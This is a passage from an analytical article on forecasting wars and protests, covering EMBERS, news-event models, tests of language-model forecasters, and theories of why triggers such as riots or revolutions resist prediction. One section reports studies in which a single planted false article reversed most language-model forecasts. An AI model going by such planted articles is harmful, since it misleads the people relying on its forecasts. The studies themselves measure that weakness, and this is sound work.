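The simple baseline model's warnings had an average quality of 3.0, equal to the best of the other four models. The volume model, the only one with economic data, scored 2.88 and issued no warnings for four of the ten countries. Recent protests were again hard to improve on as a guide to the next ones. However, the full system scored about 0.4 points higher than another simple model that used only the rate of recent protests. The advantage rose to about 1 point when warnings had to be within 300 kilometres of the protest, so the extra sources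 and models improved the warnings.

*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that results had improved by the end of the third year, with average quality of 3.4, precision of 87%, recall of 79% and lead time of almost ten days. Lead time was the easiest of IARPA's targets to meet because unions and parties often announce protests weeks ahead so that people know where and when to come, and the planned protest model searched for those announcements.

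That model produced about 68% of the warnings during the mass protests in Brazil in June 2013, which began over an increase in bus fares. EMBERS missed the start but forecast the later growth and spread of the protests. This approach is harder to apply to armed conflict because rebels rarely announce the date of their first attack in advance.

EMBERS's forecasts also depended heavily on details of its software. In early 2015 the team switched to a new program for recognising dates in text. The program did not support Portuguese, so the team translated its Spanish rules, but the translated rules were not good enough. As a result, the planned protest model performed much worse in Brazil, and EMBERS missed the surge in March, when about a million people demonstrated against the president. In Mexico, protesters used the hashtag "#1Dmx" for a national protest on 1 December 2014, which EMBERS did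 not recognise as a date. It predicted a nationwide protest that day but missed the protest's size and the individual cities involved.

Muthiah and colleagues tested how much each kind of source contributed by running the system with only one kind at a time. The table shows how each measure changed compared with using both kinds.

| Sources used | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
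| Social media only | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Non-social sources only, such as news and blogs | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

Adding social media to the other sources raised the share of protests the system caught by about half, but the warnings came later and were less reliable, with lead time falling by 23% and precision by 44%. A police force planning its shifts might accept that, but an embassy that wants only a few reliable warnings might prefer to leave social media out.

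This is one of the few direct tests of adding another kind of source to news, and one measure improved while the others got worse. The test doesn't show whether economic data helped, because Muthiah and colleagues did not remove food prices or exchange rates separately.

### Adding news events to slower data

Other researchers have started with slow-moving indicators and added event data drawn from news reports. Comparing forecasts with and without the event data shows whether current news improves the timing of a model that already identifies which countries are at risk.

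Herlé (2023) tried this for conflict between states in *Catching the trigger?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, working with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank. He forecast militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. This category is much broader than armed conflict because a dispute can end without any deaths. Each observation covered one pair of states in one month, from 1995 to 2014.

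Herlé used 11 structural indicators, including how long a pair of states had been at peace with each other. He then added 268 text features from ICEWS, each a count of one kind of event between the two states in a given month. The models predicted whether a dispute was under way, whether a new one would start and how far it would escalate. Adding the event data did not improve results on any of the three tasks. The models identified ongoing disputes well, but Herlé judged their predictions of new ones too poor for early warning.

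Herlé suggests one possible reason, which is that monthly counts may hide the useful information. A count of threats, for example, does not show whether they came before or after an offer to negotiate. Another possible reason is that the data included only 830 onsets, about three for each event feature, so a model can easily fit chance patterns instead of real warning signs. A small set of events chosen for relevance might do better.

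The scores for ongoing disputes would also be worse in real use. Herlé removed most of the peaceful cases, so half of the test cases were conflicts. With the real share of peaceful cases, far more of the warnings would be false. This does not affect the main comparison, because the models with and without event data had the same balance of cases.

The result for civil war is slightly more encouraging. Chiba and Gleditsch (2017), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, found modest gains from adding event data to a model based on inequality and the grievances of excluded groups. That is plausible, because such grievances change slowly and can't by themselves show when a group will turn to violence. Together with Herlé's result, this suggests that event data can help with timing, but that simply adding every available count is unlikely to help much.

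### What could fill the gaps in news?

The table lists weaknesses of news text and indicators that might make up for them. It includes slow-moving indicators and death counts for comparison. The last column covers only improvements in forecasts, not in explanations of conflict.

| Weakness of news text | Indicator that could help | How often it appears | Has a test shown a gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
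| Reporters may notice hardship only when people protest | Food prices | Monthly | No clear gain. Bellemare shows that they help to explain unrest. |
| Frequent reports of a dispute do not show how likely it is to cause serious damage | Government bond prices | Daily | No. Rexer and colleagues found no general fall before outbreaks. |
| Articles may miss a sudden loss of confidence in the economy | Exchange rates | Daily | Unknown. EMBERS used them, but Muthiah and colleagues did not test them separately. |
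| Censors can keep unrest out of the newspapers | Google searches and Wikipedia page views | Continuously | Page views improved forecasts of changes in battle deaths. A gain over news is unproven. |
| Newspapers may leave out calls to protest | Social media | Continuously | Yes for recall, but precision and lead time got worse. |
| Poor, peaceful countries get little coverage | Infant mortality and type of government | Yearly | They did better than past violence after a long peace, but similar data did not improve Mueller and Rauh's news topics. |
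| The amount of coverage is a poor measure of current violence | UCDP death counts | Monthly | Yes, a large gain in countries with recent violence, but almost none after a long peace. |

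## Do large language models forecast conflict better?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, could use most of these sources without anyone turning them into numbers first. A user can paste in articles, prices and death counts and ask how likely a war is. These models need no special training for the task, unlike the transformers that Croicu and von der Maase trained on conflict data.

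A language model can forecast from what it learned in training, or it can reason over recent articles it is given. Researchers have used conflict data to test forecasts based on training alone, and the results were poor. Most tests that give the model articles cover world events in general, not just conflict.

### Forecasting from memory

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whether violence would escalate in 22 countries. Each question gave only the country's name and the dates of a 30-day period. The right answer was "yes" if ACLED's death count rose more than 30% above its recent level. Nemkova had 74 months of data for each country, from January 2020 to February 2026, and tested the models on the most recent 40%. Violence escalated in 132 of the 660 test cases.

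Nemkova suspected that the models would do worse on countries that the English-language press neglects, because they learn mostly from English text. To measure coverage, Nemkova divided the number of articles by the number of violent events and protests:

articles per event = average monthly articles in GDELT / average monthly events in ACLED

The number of articles per event ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Ukraine had the most articles, about 1.1 million, but only 4.2 per event, because ACLED recorded more than 266,000 events there. Nemkova called countries with up to 2 articles per event under-covered and those with more than 10 over-covered.

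Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven under-covered countries, which include Myanmar, DR Congo and Yemen. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the 120 cases from the four over-covered countries (Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland), so it missed all five escalations that occurred there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models "categorize" conflict rather than forecast it, labelling a country as dangerous or safe whatever the month.

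For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression on 968 earlier cases. It used eleven features of the violence in the previous 30 days, such as the number of deaths and whether they were rising, but not the country's name. Nemkova also tested the language models with three months of ACLED event counts added to their prompts. The table shows the results. The numbers of warnings are approximate because Nemkova reports rates rather than counts.

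| Forecaster | Warnings (of 660 cases) | Escalations caught (of 132) | Warnings that proved right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on recent violence | 256 | 78 | 30% | 0.402 |
| Llama, country and dates only | 456 | 110 | 24% | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 273 | 68 | 25% | 0.333 |
| Always "yes" | 660 | 132 | 20% | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 201 | 42 | 21% | 0.252 |
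| GPT-4o with event counts | 154 | 24 | 16% | 0.168 |

The regression did best, and GPT-4o's F1 was no higher than always predicting "yes" would score. The event counts lowered both models' overall scores and helped only in the over-covered countries, where GPT-4o now correctly predicted three of the five escalations.

### Was the comparison fair?

The models gave the same answer every month partly because the questions contained so little information. Each gave only a country, such as South Sudan, and a date, with nothing about whether violence was rising there. A model could therefore tell the months apart only if its training text covered events in them. The test cases start in about September 2023, and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) gives that month as the end of GPT-4o's training text, so the text covered almost none of the test period.

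A forecaster with no information about the month gets the highest F1 by always saying "yes". Suppose violence escalates in a share *p* of cases and the forecaster says "yes" at random in a share *q* of them. Precision is then *p* and recall is *q*, so

F1 = 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*)

which rises with *q* and is highest when *q* is 1. In the under-covered countries *p* was about 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. That was Llama's score, and the regression's was practically the same. About 29% of the regression's warnings in those countries were right, compared with 25% for warnings issued at random, so recent violence was not much help there either.

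GPT-4o's answers for the over-covered countries also look more reasonable when compared with what happened. It was right in 115 of 120 cases, and Poland and Belarus had no escalations. Violence escalated six times as often in the under-covered countries as in the over-covered ones, so even a forecaster who had read equally about both groups would have rated the under-covered countries as more dangerous. Lack of coverage can't be the whole explanation, because both models missed all eight escalations in Lebanon and all six in Colombia, which are in the middle group for coverage.

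The regression also had big advantages. It had learned from hundreds of past cases what tends to come before an escalation, while the language models saw no examples and read no news. Even the event counts that Nemkova added were less useful than the regression's data, because they covered the three months before the regression's 30-day window and the question was about deaths, not events. Nemkova chose them because event counts come out sooner than death counts.

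Llama's F1 fell when it was given event counts, partly because it stopped predicting escalation indiscriminately. In the under-covered countries, its precision rose slightly, from 25% to 30%, but it caught only 21 of the 53 escalations. GPT-4o's decline is more serious because its warnings were right less often than random ones would have been. Nemkova suggests that the models lack a baseline for how many events are normal in each country. Two hundred events in three months may be normal for Myanmar but alarming in South Sudan.

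More data did not solve the problem. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested whether Llama could predict if deaths would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next two weeks. Deaths rose that much in 21% of the 310 cases, which came from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. This time the prompt included 60 days of conflict statistics, socioeconomic indicators, topic data and the forecasts of two machine-learning models. When Llama answered straight away, its F1 was 0.278 and about 22% of its warnings were right, hardly better than the 21% expected by chance.

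Llama's F1 rose to 0.379 when it first had to identify the main weakness in the evidence, such as conflicting sources, and then take a step to address it, such as comparing those sources one by one. Always predicting "yes" would have scored 0.347. When Nemkova and Indukuri picked the weakness at random, Llama scored 0.338, and the difference from its score with the real diagnosis was not statistically significant.

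These results are good evidence against using Llama-3.3 or GPT-4o in this way, but weak evidence about current models. Both models date from 2024 and have fallen far behind the best ones. Nemkova did not let the models search for news or test newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with models from 2026, so the best evidence on those comes from tests on other questions about world events.

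### Does it help to supply news?

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, compared language models' forecasts with and without news. They used 150 yes-or-no questions about events in the first seven months of 2025, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites, with 25 in each of six categories. Four models answered each question twice, first with no news and then with up to ten extracts from articles published before the question opened. The table shows the share of correct answers in two of the categories.

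| Model | Geopolitics, no news | Geopolitics, with news | Finance, no news | Finance, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 80% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 80% | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 76% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 84% | 56% | 60% |

News improved all four models' scores on finance questions but none of their scores on geopolitics questions. With news, Claude and DeepSeek each got one fewer geopolitics question right, and GPT-4.1 got three fewer. Each category had only 25 questions, so a single question changes a score by four percentage points. The high scores without news may also overstate the models' forecasting skill. About 70% of questions on the forecasting website Metaculus end in "no", and if the same was true here, a model could do well just by answering "no".

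Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some of these can't be right. GPT-4.1 has a Brier score of 0.40 for geopolitics without news, although 88% of its answers were correct. If 22 of 25 forecasts are on the right side of 50%, the worst possible score is

(22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 25 = 0.34

The calculation probably treated some of the model's confidence in a "no" as the probability of a "yes". This problem doesn't affect the shares of correct answers.

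The models' explanations suggest why news can make forecasts worse. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly predicted that they would not, with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that such an increase was "likely", it changed its answer to yes. Karkar and Chopra call this rumour overweighting, and they also found that models gave recent headlines too much weight compared with longer trends. Both mistakes would be serious in conflict forecasting, because newspapers report threats of war far more prominently than the quiet weeks when no war follows.

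Supplying a model with news articles doesn't help where no articles exist. Myanmar had only 0.29 English-language articles per event, so at least 71% of its events would have no article even if every article covered a different event. Language models can read many languages, so local reports could fill part of this gap, but these studies did not test that.

### How the answer can leak into a test

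Researchers usually test a conflict model on past years, building it only from text published before each forecast, as Mueller and Rauh did. They can't do this with an existing language model because they can't remove the later text from its training. For example, a model trained on text from 2024 has been trained on reports of the war that broke out in Sudan in April 2023. If it is asked whether war will break out there that month, a correct answer may come from those reports rather than from any ability to forecast.

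*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research finding that telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably work. Some leaks of later information are also hard to notice. Even if a model can't recall the outbreak of a war, it has learned from text that names the war's generals much more often than text from before the war did, so a question that mentions one of them contains a hint.

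Answers can also leak in through a search engine. Karkar and Chopra set a date limit on their searches but still found articles published after it, which they removed. Even a small share of such articles can matter. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a test on past questions in which the AIA Forecaster, an automated system, narrowly beat the median of expert forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. If a system reads 30 results for each question and the leaks are spread at random, about 39% of the questions will have at least one leak.

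Leaks of this kind can be avoided. Lu collected the news for 334 questions after the events, using a date limit, and for another 130 questions on the day each one opened, when no article could contain the answer. OpenAI's o3, the best model on the first set, had a Brier score of 0.135 on that set and 0.138 on the second. The two sets had different questions, but a large leak in the first would probably have produced a bigger gap.

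The safest test uses events that happened after the model's training ended. Li and colleagues did this with the war that began when Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. For each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, they gave leading models only the news published up to that moment. The test had 42 questions whose answers they could later check. The models' reasoning was good on military costs, deterrence and oil supplies, but less reliable on politics among many actors, such as what a new leader's signals meant. The models first predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly, then moved towards predicting a longer war as events unfolded.

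This study comes closest to testing 2026 models on an actual war, but it doesn't show whether they can give early warning. Li and colleagues chose the moments because they turned out to be important, and every question concerned a crisis that did lead to war. Some models predicted escalation before the first strikes. To judge whether that shows forecasting skill, researchers would need to test the same models on crises that did not lead to war and count the false alarms. Li and colleagues say they did not intend the study as a forecasting benchmark.

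Testing only on new events also makes it very difficult to measure how well language models predict hard onsets. Mueller and Rauh found that after ten years of peace, a country's risk of an outbreak is 0.2% a month. A hundred such countries would have two or three outbreaks a year, so it would take about eight years to collect 20, and by then the model that made the forecasts would be long out of date.

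### Are models as good as expert forecasters?

On general questions about world events, the best AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. A 2025 study by Lu appears to show the models far behind. Lu gave 12 models 30 news summaries for each Metaculus question and compared them with forecasters whom Metaculus had paid for their good records. The headline Brier scores were 0.135 for o3 and 0.023 for the experts.

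These two figures are not comparable because the experts' 0.023 is their median score over the questions, while o3's 0.135 is an average. A median does not reflect the size of the largest errors. If a forecaster gives 85% to the right answer on most questions, the median is 0.15², or 0.0225, however bad the other forecasts are. The experts' average was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's, though they answered fewer than half as many questions. On the second, smaller set of questions, the experts' average was 0.122, slightly better than o3's. Lu's data therefore show no clear gap in either direction.

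All but one of the models did better on politics than on economics, although many of the politics questions were about the American election. Both DeepSeek models did not answer nine questions about China and Taiwan because the company's service censors the subject. A forecasting system built on them would have produced no forecasts about one of the world's most dangerous disputes.

Later tournaments show how quickly the models have improved. For Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, published in September 2026, a team of ten automated forecasters, or bots, competed with ten professionals on 99 questions. Metaculus scored each question by

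100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. The bots averaged −1.25, a difference that chance could explain, compared with −20 in the spring of 2025. If the professionals had given 80% to the right answer, a score of −1.25 would mean that the bots gave it 79%, and −20 would mean 65%.

Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The bots had slightly more recent news because they answered in the last hour and a half of the three days the professionals had. The bots did worse on yes-or-no questions, the usual form for questions about war, with an average score of −2.5.

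To find out why some bots did better, Metaculus also compared two versions of each of eight models. The version that reasoned for longer did better every time, which is one reason to expect current models to improve on Nemkova's results. Among bots that used DeepSeek-R1, one with access to a news service scored higher than one that did no research, but the difference was within the margin of error.

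The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark whose questions are only about events that have not happened yet. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the other half are generated from databases, including ACLED's.

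The human scores date from 2024, however, and the institute relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute is comparing the models with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

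A bigger problem for conflict forecasting is that forecasters in the main ForecastBench ranking see a market price for each market question, recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. That price already combines the judgement of many people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price provided. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. In August, the top AI system scored 76.6 on the market questions and the superforecasters 75.6, while copying the price would have scored about 71. On this scale, 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

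ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. Their median score was 68 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is close to what answering 50% every time would earn. The best systems search for news and combine several models, so they might score much higher than that without a price, but Dominus had no data to check this. Performance without a price matters most for forecasting hard onsets, because nobody runs a prediction market on a quiet province that might see its first rebellion in decades.

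Metaculus and ForecastBench both include conflict-related questions, but these results don't include separate scores for them. A system could match the superforecasters overall but do worse on wars, and readers could not tell from the overall score.

### Fabricated news

Governments and armed groups often spread false reports, and a system that reads news from the open web may take them at face value. Two studies from late 2026 measured how far planted articles can move a forecast. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found that models reversed 74% to 82% of their forecasts, depending on the model, after reading a single invented article that contradicted the forecast. On political questions, the three forecasting systems they tested reversed between 63% and 88% of their forecasts. A genuine article changed the forecast about a third as often.

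In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) studied smaller models that anyone can download. One false article reversed 56% of the forecasts it opposed. Five false articles raised the Brier score of the most accurate system from 0.18 to 0.37, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. The models treated almost any relevant article as strong evidence, so they could also go badly wrong when genuine news pointed in the wrong direction.

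A single false report affects the older methods less. On conflictforecast.org, a 300-word article about a country with 10,000 words of coverage that month makes up 3% of the text, and the running average reduces its effect further. The site also takes its articles from a fixed set of news organisations instead of the open web. A sustained propaganda campaign in the local media that BBC Monitoring translates could still shift the topics, especially in a country with little other coverage.

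## Can the event that sets off a war or revolution be predicted?

A forecaster can estimate that a country has a 10% risk of war in the coming year without being able to say which event would start it, or on what day. Many wars and revolutions begin with a *trigger*, a single event such as a killing, a death at a protest or a leader's decision. For example, Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire in a provincial Tunisian town on 17 December 2010, and the president fled the country four weeks later. Researchers in several fields have argued that forecasters will keep failing to predict such events, or their effects, even with much better data. They give different reasons, some of which would rule out more forecasting than others.

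### A riot that depends on one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them, such as whether to join a riot or a strike. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must join before they will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 waits until 80 others are rioting, when the police are less likely to arrest any one person.

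In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. The two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. The window still breaks, but the riot ends there because one rioter is not enough to bring in anybody else.

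Granovetter imagined how newspapers would cover the two events. They would describe the first as the work of "a crowd of radicals" and the second as one disturbed troublemaker among a group of solid citizens. Both descriptions would be wrong, because 99 of the 100 people are the same in both crowds. A forecasting model trained on such articles would treat the two crowds as very different, and the articles would appear only after the riot had or hadn't happened.

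In a real city one missing person would hardly matter, because somebody else would have nearly the same threshold. But small differences can also matter in large crowds without such gaps. If *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd that is rioting at one moment, the share at the next moment is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

where *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of the crowd. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 12 percentage points, the riot stops at about 4% of the crowd. If it is 13 points, the share of rioters goes from 3% to 4%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 16%, 23%, 45%, 94% and finally 100%.

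After two steps, about 3% of the first crowd and 4% of the second are rioting, so a reporter at the scene would have little idea which riot would grow. A pollster might do better by surveying the city beforehand. If 2,000 people answered honestly, the survey would estimate the spread of thresholds with a standard error of about 0.2 points, small enough to tell a spread of 12 from one of 13. With only 100 people, the standard error would be about 0.85 points, too large to tell them apart. The model therefore leaves riots predictable in principle, but only with precise data on what people would do in a situation that most of them have never faced.

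### Discontent that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people living under a dictatorship won't answer honestly when asked about the government. Those who dislike it hide their views as long as the opposition looks weak, because open opposition is dangerous. Kuran calls this *preference falsification*.

In his model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing two things. They gain more from siding with a large group than with a small one, and they pay a psychological price for pretending. Let *x* be a person's private view, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let *S* be the share of people the person expects to support the opposition. In the simplest version, siding with the opposition is worth *S* + *x* and siding with the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). The person joins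 the opposition when

*S* > 1 − *x*

Suppose everyone's private view in a country is 0.8, so nearly everyone hates the government, but each person will join the opposition only if they expect more than 20% of the others to join. If they all expect 15%, nobody joins, and the government appears to have complete support. If some small event raises their expectation to 25%, everyone joins, even though nobody has changed their mind about the government.

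In Kuran's historical examples, even people with excellent information and a great deal to lose failed to foresee revolutions. In September 1977 a CIA study described the Shah of Iran's position as very secure, and 16 months later he left the country. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told his associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put out the fire. Khomeini's permission to stay in France ran only until the following April, and in December 1978 his aides were still trying to find him another place of exile. Lenin told an audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see the great Russian explosion. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders "but nothing serious".

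Newspapers report what people do and say in public, so a model that relies on them cannot directly measure what people hide. An ordinary opinion poll has the same problem if people suspect that the police will see their answers.

Some of the changes Kuran considers important were public, though. Before the revolutions in France and Iran, both governments had become less repressive. The Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians who came before military courts. Critics could then speak more openly, which let others see how many people agreed with them. News coverage of these changes might have pushed a model's forecast in the wrong direction. In the 2018 study by Mueller and Rauh, more coverage of courts was associated with a lower risk of conflict, so a run of articles about open trials could have made Iran look safer.

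Kuran chose to study only revolutions that nobody expected, comparing this to medical research on why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. His cases therefore can't show what share of revolutions come as a surprise. He mentions that prolonged civil wars may build up more visibly. In a later article, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), he expected more such surprises, and in February 2011 he applied the same explanation to Tunisia in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*. He was right that there would be more, but it is hard to imagine what would have proved him wrong other than several decades without an unexpected revolution.

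### Why rivals may not foresee their own war

Bargaining makes war between two governments hard to predict, even though the dispute involves far fewer people than a revolution and both sides have intelligence services. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the settlement they would eventually reach by fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, identifies two main reasons rational governments might still fail to agree. Each may have private information about its strength and determination and a reason to bluff, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

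Starting from the first explanation, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that only what the two governments don't know can cause a war. A government that knows a demand will lead to war can ask for less, so whatever both sides know about the danger affects the terms of the deal. A researcher with the same information as the two governments therefore can't tell which disputes will end in fighting either. The title refers to the statistical term for the part of an outcome that a model leaves unexplained.

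His example has two states, A and B, dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the winner takes everything. War would cost A $20, so A's expected gain from fighting is 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30. Only B knows what war would cost B. Suppose that cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50. A makes one demand, and B either accepts or fights.

If A demands $65, B can keep $35 without a war. Fighting is worth $50 minus its cost to B, so B will fight if its cost is below $15, which has a 30% chance. On average A gets

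0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 65 = $54.50

No other demand gets A more on average. Asking for only $50 would guarantee peace but get A less on average, so A knowingly accepts a 30% risk of war. If A knew B's cost, it would adjust its demand and there would be no war.

Gartzke originally put the risk in this example at 50%, and wrote that predicting which crises become wars would probably be "little better than the naive predictions of random chance". *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke, 2003) corrected his mistake, which was to overlook that A considers its own losses when it decides how much to demand. The same calculation with other costs gives the following results.

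| Cost of war to A | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $70 | 40% |
| $20 | $65 | 30% |
| $30 | $60 | 20% |
| $40 | $55 | 10% |

Coletta and Gartzke presented the correction as bad news for researchers, who can no longer test the theory by checking whether half of all crises end in war. But it could help forecasters, because the probability of war varies from crisis to crisis, even though chance still decides how any single crisis ends. A forecaster who could estimate the costs of war would know which crises were four times as likely as others to end in war. Coletta and Gartzke doubt that anyone can measure those costs well.

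The argument also applies only to wars that start because of private information, a narrower set than its title suggests. When the problem is a lack of trust, both sides may see a war coming and still be unable to prevent it. For example, rebels who are about to hand in their weapons may have good reason to expect that the government will then break its promises. Gartzke considers such wars rare between states but acknowledges that trust seems to be a more prominent problem in civil wars, which make up most of the armed conflicts that forecasters try to predict.

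He also assumes that leaders' beliefs are right on average. If leaders are instead systematically too confident, an outsider could learn to correct for that. He accepts that someone with access to the rivals' secrets might be able to predict a war.

### The path of a bullet

None of these models proves that chance has large effects in real politics. Historians can always argue that deeper causes would have produced much the same result. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this by comparing successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders. They counted 298 attempts since 1875, of which 59 succeeded, according to NBER's summary of their study, *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008).

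Countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from other countries in many ways. But once an assassin has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies is largely luck. Jones and Olken found that, apart from the type of weapon, little about the attack or the country predicted whether the leader would survive. Failed attempts can therefore serve as a control group for successful ones.

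After an assassination attempt on an autocrat, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year if the autocrat died than if the autocrat survived. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow regular procedures. Killing democratic leaders had no substantial effect on institutions. Successful assassinations tended to worsen small conflicts already under way, but may have hastened the end of larger wars.

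This is the best evidence that a small accident can change a country's politics, because it comes from a comparison rather than a story told afterwards. The 13 points are the difference between successful and failed attempts, so the comparison alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Part of the difference may come from failed attempts, after which autocrats can crack down on their opponents, but a further analysis suggests that successful attempts have a much larger effect.

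Such accidents are also rare. A leader's chance of being assassinated is now below 0.3% a year. Multiplied by the 13-point effect, that adds less than 0.04 percentage points to an average autocracy's yearly chance of moving towards democracy. A forecaster covering 170 countries can ignore so small an addition, although an assassination may be decisive in one of them. The study also offers little direct evidence about how wars start, since its findings on conflict concern fighting already under way. Its data leave out the most famous assassination of this kind, that of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, because he was heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne and not the country's leader.

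### What forecasters expected before the Arab uprisings

The uprisings of 2011 allow a check on real forecasts, because the Failed States Index, one of the best-known measures of political risk, came out every year beforehand. The index, now called the Fragile States Index, is the Fund for Peace's ranking of countries on twelve indicators, including group grievances, public services, human rights and the legitimacy of the state. In *Did We See It Coming?*, Werrell, Femia and Sternberg (2015) traced the rankings of Syria and Egypt, two of the countries that had uprisings. Between 2006 and 2010, Syria improved from the 33rd most fragile country to the 48th, and Egypt from 31st to 49th. Both countries' rankings worsened sharply after the uprisings.

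Anyone using the index in 2010 would have looked for trouble in other countries. al-bab's *Failed States Index* (2010), a note written that July, lists the Arab countries of most concern. Somalia, Sudan, Iraq and Yemen were in the "critical" category, and Syria had just moved from "in danger" to the safer "borderline" group, which also included Egypt. Tunisia and Libya do not appear in the note. A country's rank can improve because others get worse, but Mueller and Rauh pointed out that the scores of Syria, Egypt and Libya were improving too.

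According to Werrell and colleagues, the index draws on more than 40 million articles and reports a year, so the failure was not due to a lack of news. It may have failed because it adds up twelve quite different indicators. If two indicators each worsen by 0.5 points and the other ten each improve by 0.2, the total improves by a full point, even if the two that worsened are the ones that lead to revolts.

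Nate Haken (2013) later examined the region's indicators separately for the Fund for Peace. The scores for group grievance and human rights had been worsening steadily, and the regional score for state legitimacy worsened sharply in November 2010, a month before the protests in Tunisia. Haken does not claim that the index could have predicted the uprisings. With twelve indicators and many regions, some scores will be worsening at any time, and Haken does not report how often similar changes occurred without an uprising.

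Werrell and colleagues argue that the index paid too little attention to water and food. Syria had a severe drought from 2007, which drove hundreds of thousands of people from farms into cities. Egypt imports most of its wheat, and the world wheat price rose from $157 a tonne in June 2010 to $326 in February 2011. The same article lists the ten countries that imported the most wheat per person, which allows a rough check on how well wheat imports would have worked as a warning. Leaders lost power in the uprisings in four of them (Libya, Tunisia, Yemen and Egypt) but not in the other six, which include the United Arab Emirates, Jordan, Algeria and Cuba. Syria is not on the list. Four correct warnings out of ten would be a very good result for this field, but researchers picked this indicator after the uprisings had happened.

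News models did somewhat better for Syria, at least in hindsight. Mueller and Rauh's 2018 model, which used newspaper topics, ranked Syria, but not Libya, among the countries most at risk in 2011. It forecast armed conflict, so it could not have covered the revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt, which brought down presidents without civil war. The Task Force's structural model was built to cover changes of government, but it rated full autocracies as fairly safe.

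Officials did not foresee the upheaval either. On 25 January 2011, the first day of mass protests in Egypt, the US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, said Washington considered the Egyptian government stable. President Mubarak resigned 17 days later. A study from the Israeli institute INSS (2017) has a chapter on why both intelligence agencies and academics failed to predict the upheaval, and describes the UN-sponsored Arab Human Development Report as an unheeded warning. That report dealt with lasting problems such as the lack of political freedom. Like Lagi and Bar-Yam's warning about food prices, it identified a source of trouble but not which governments would fall.

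### Invasions and surprise attacks

Statistical models failed to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 for a different reason, which is that few were designed to predict invasions. The forecasts that Mueller and colleagues publish leave them out, and so do structural models such as the Task Force's. A structural indicator such as infant mortality in Ukraine does not help predict a decision made in Moscow. Models based on past violence would have rated Ukraine as dangerous in any month since fighting began in the Donbas region in 2014, so a high rating would not have shown that an invasion was close.

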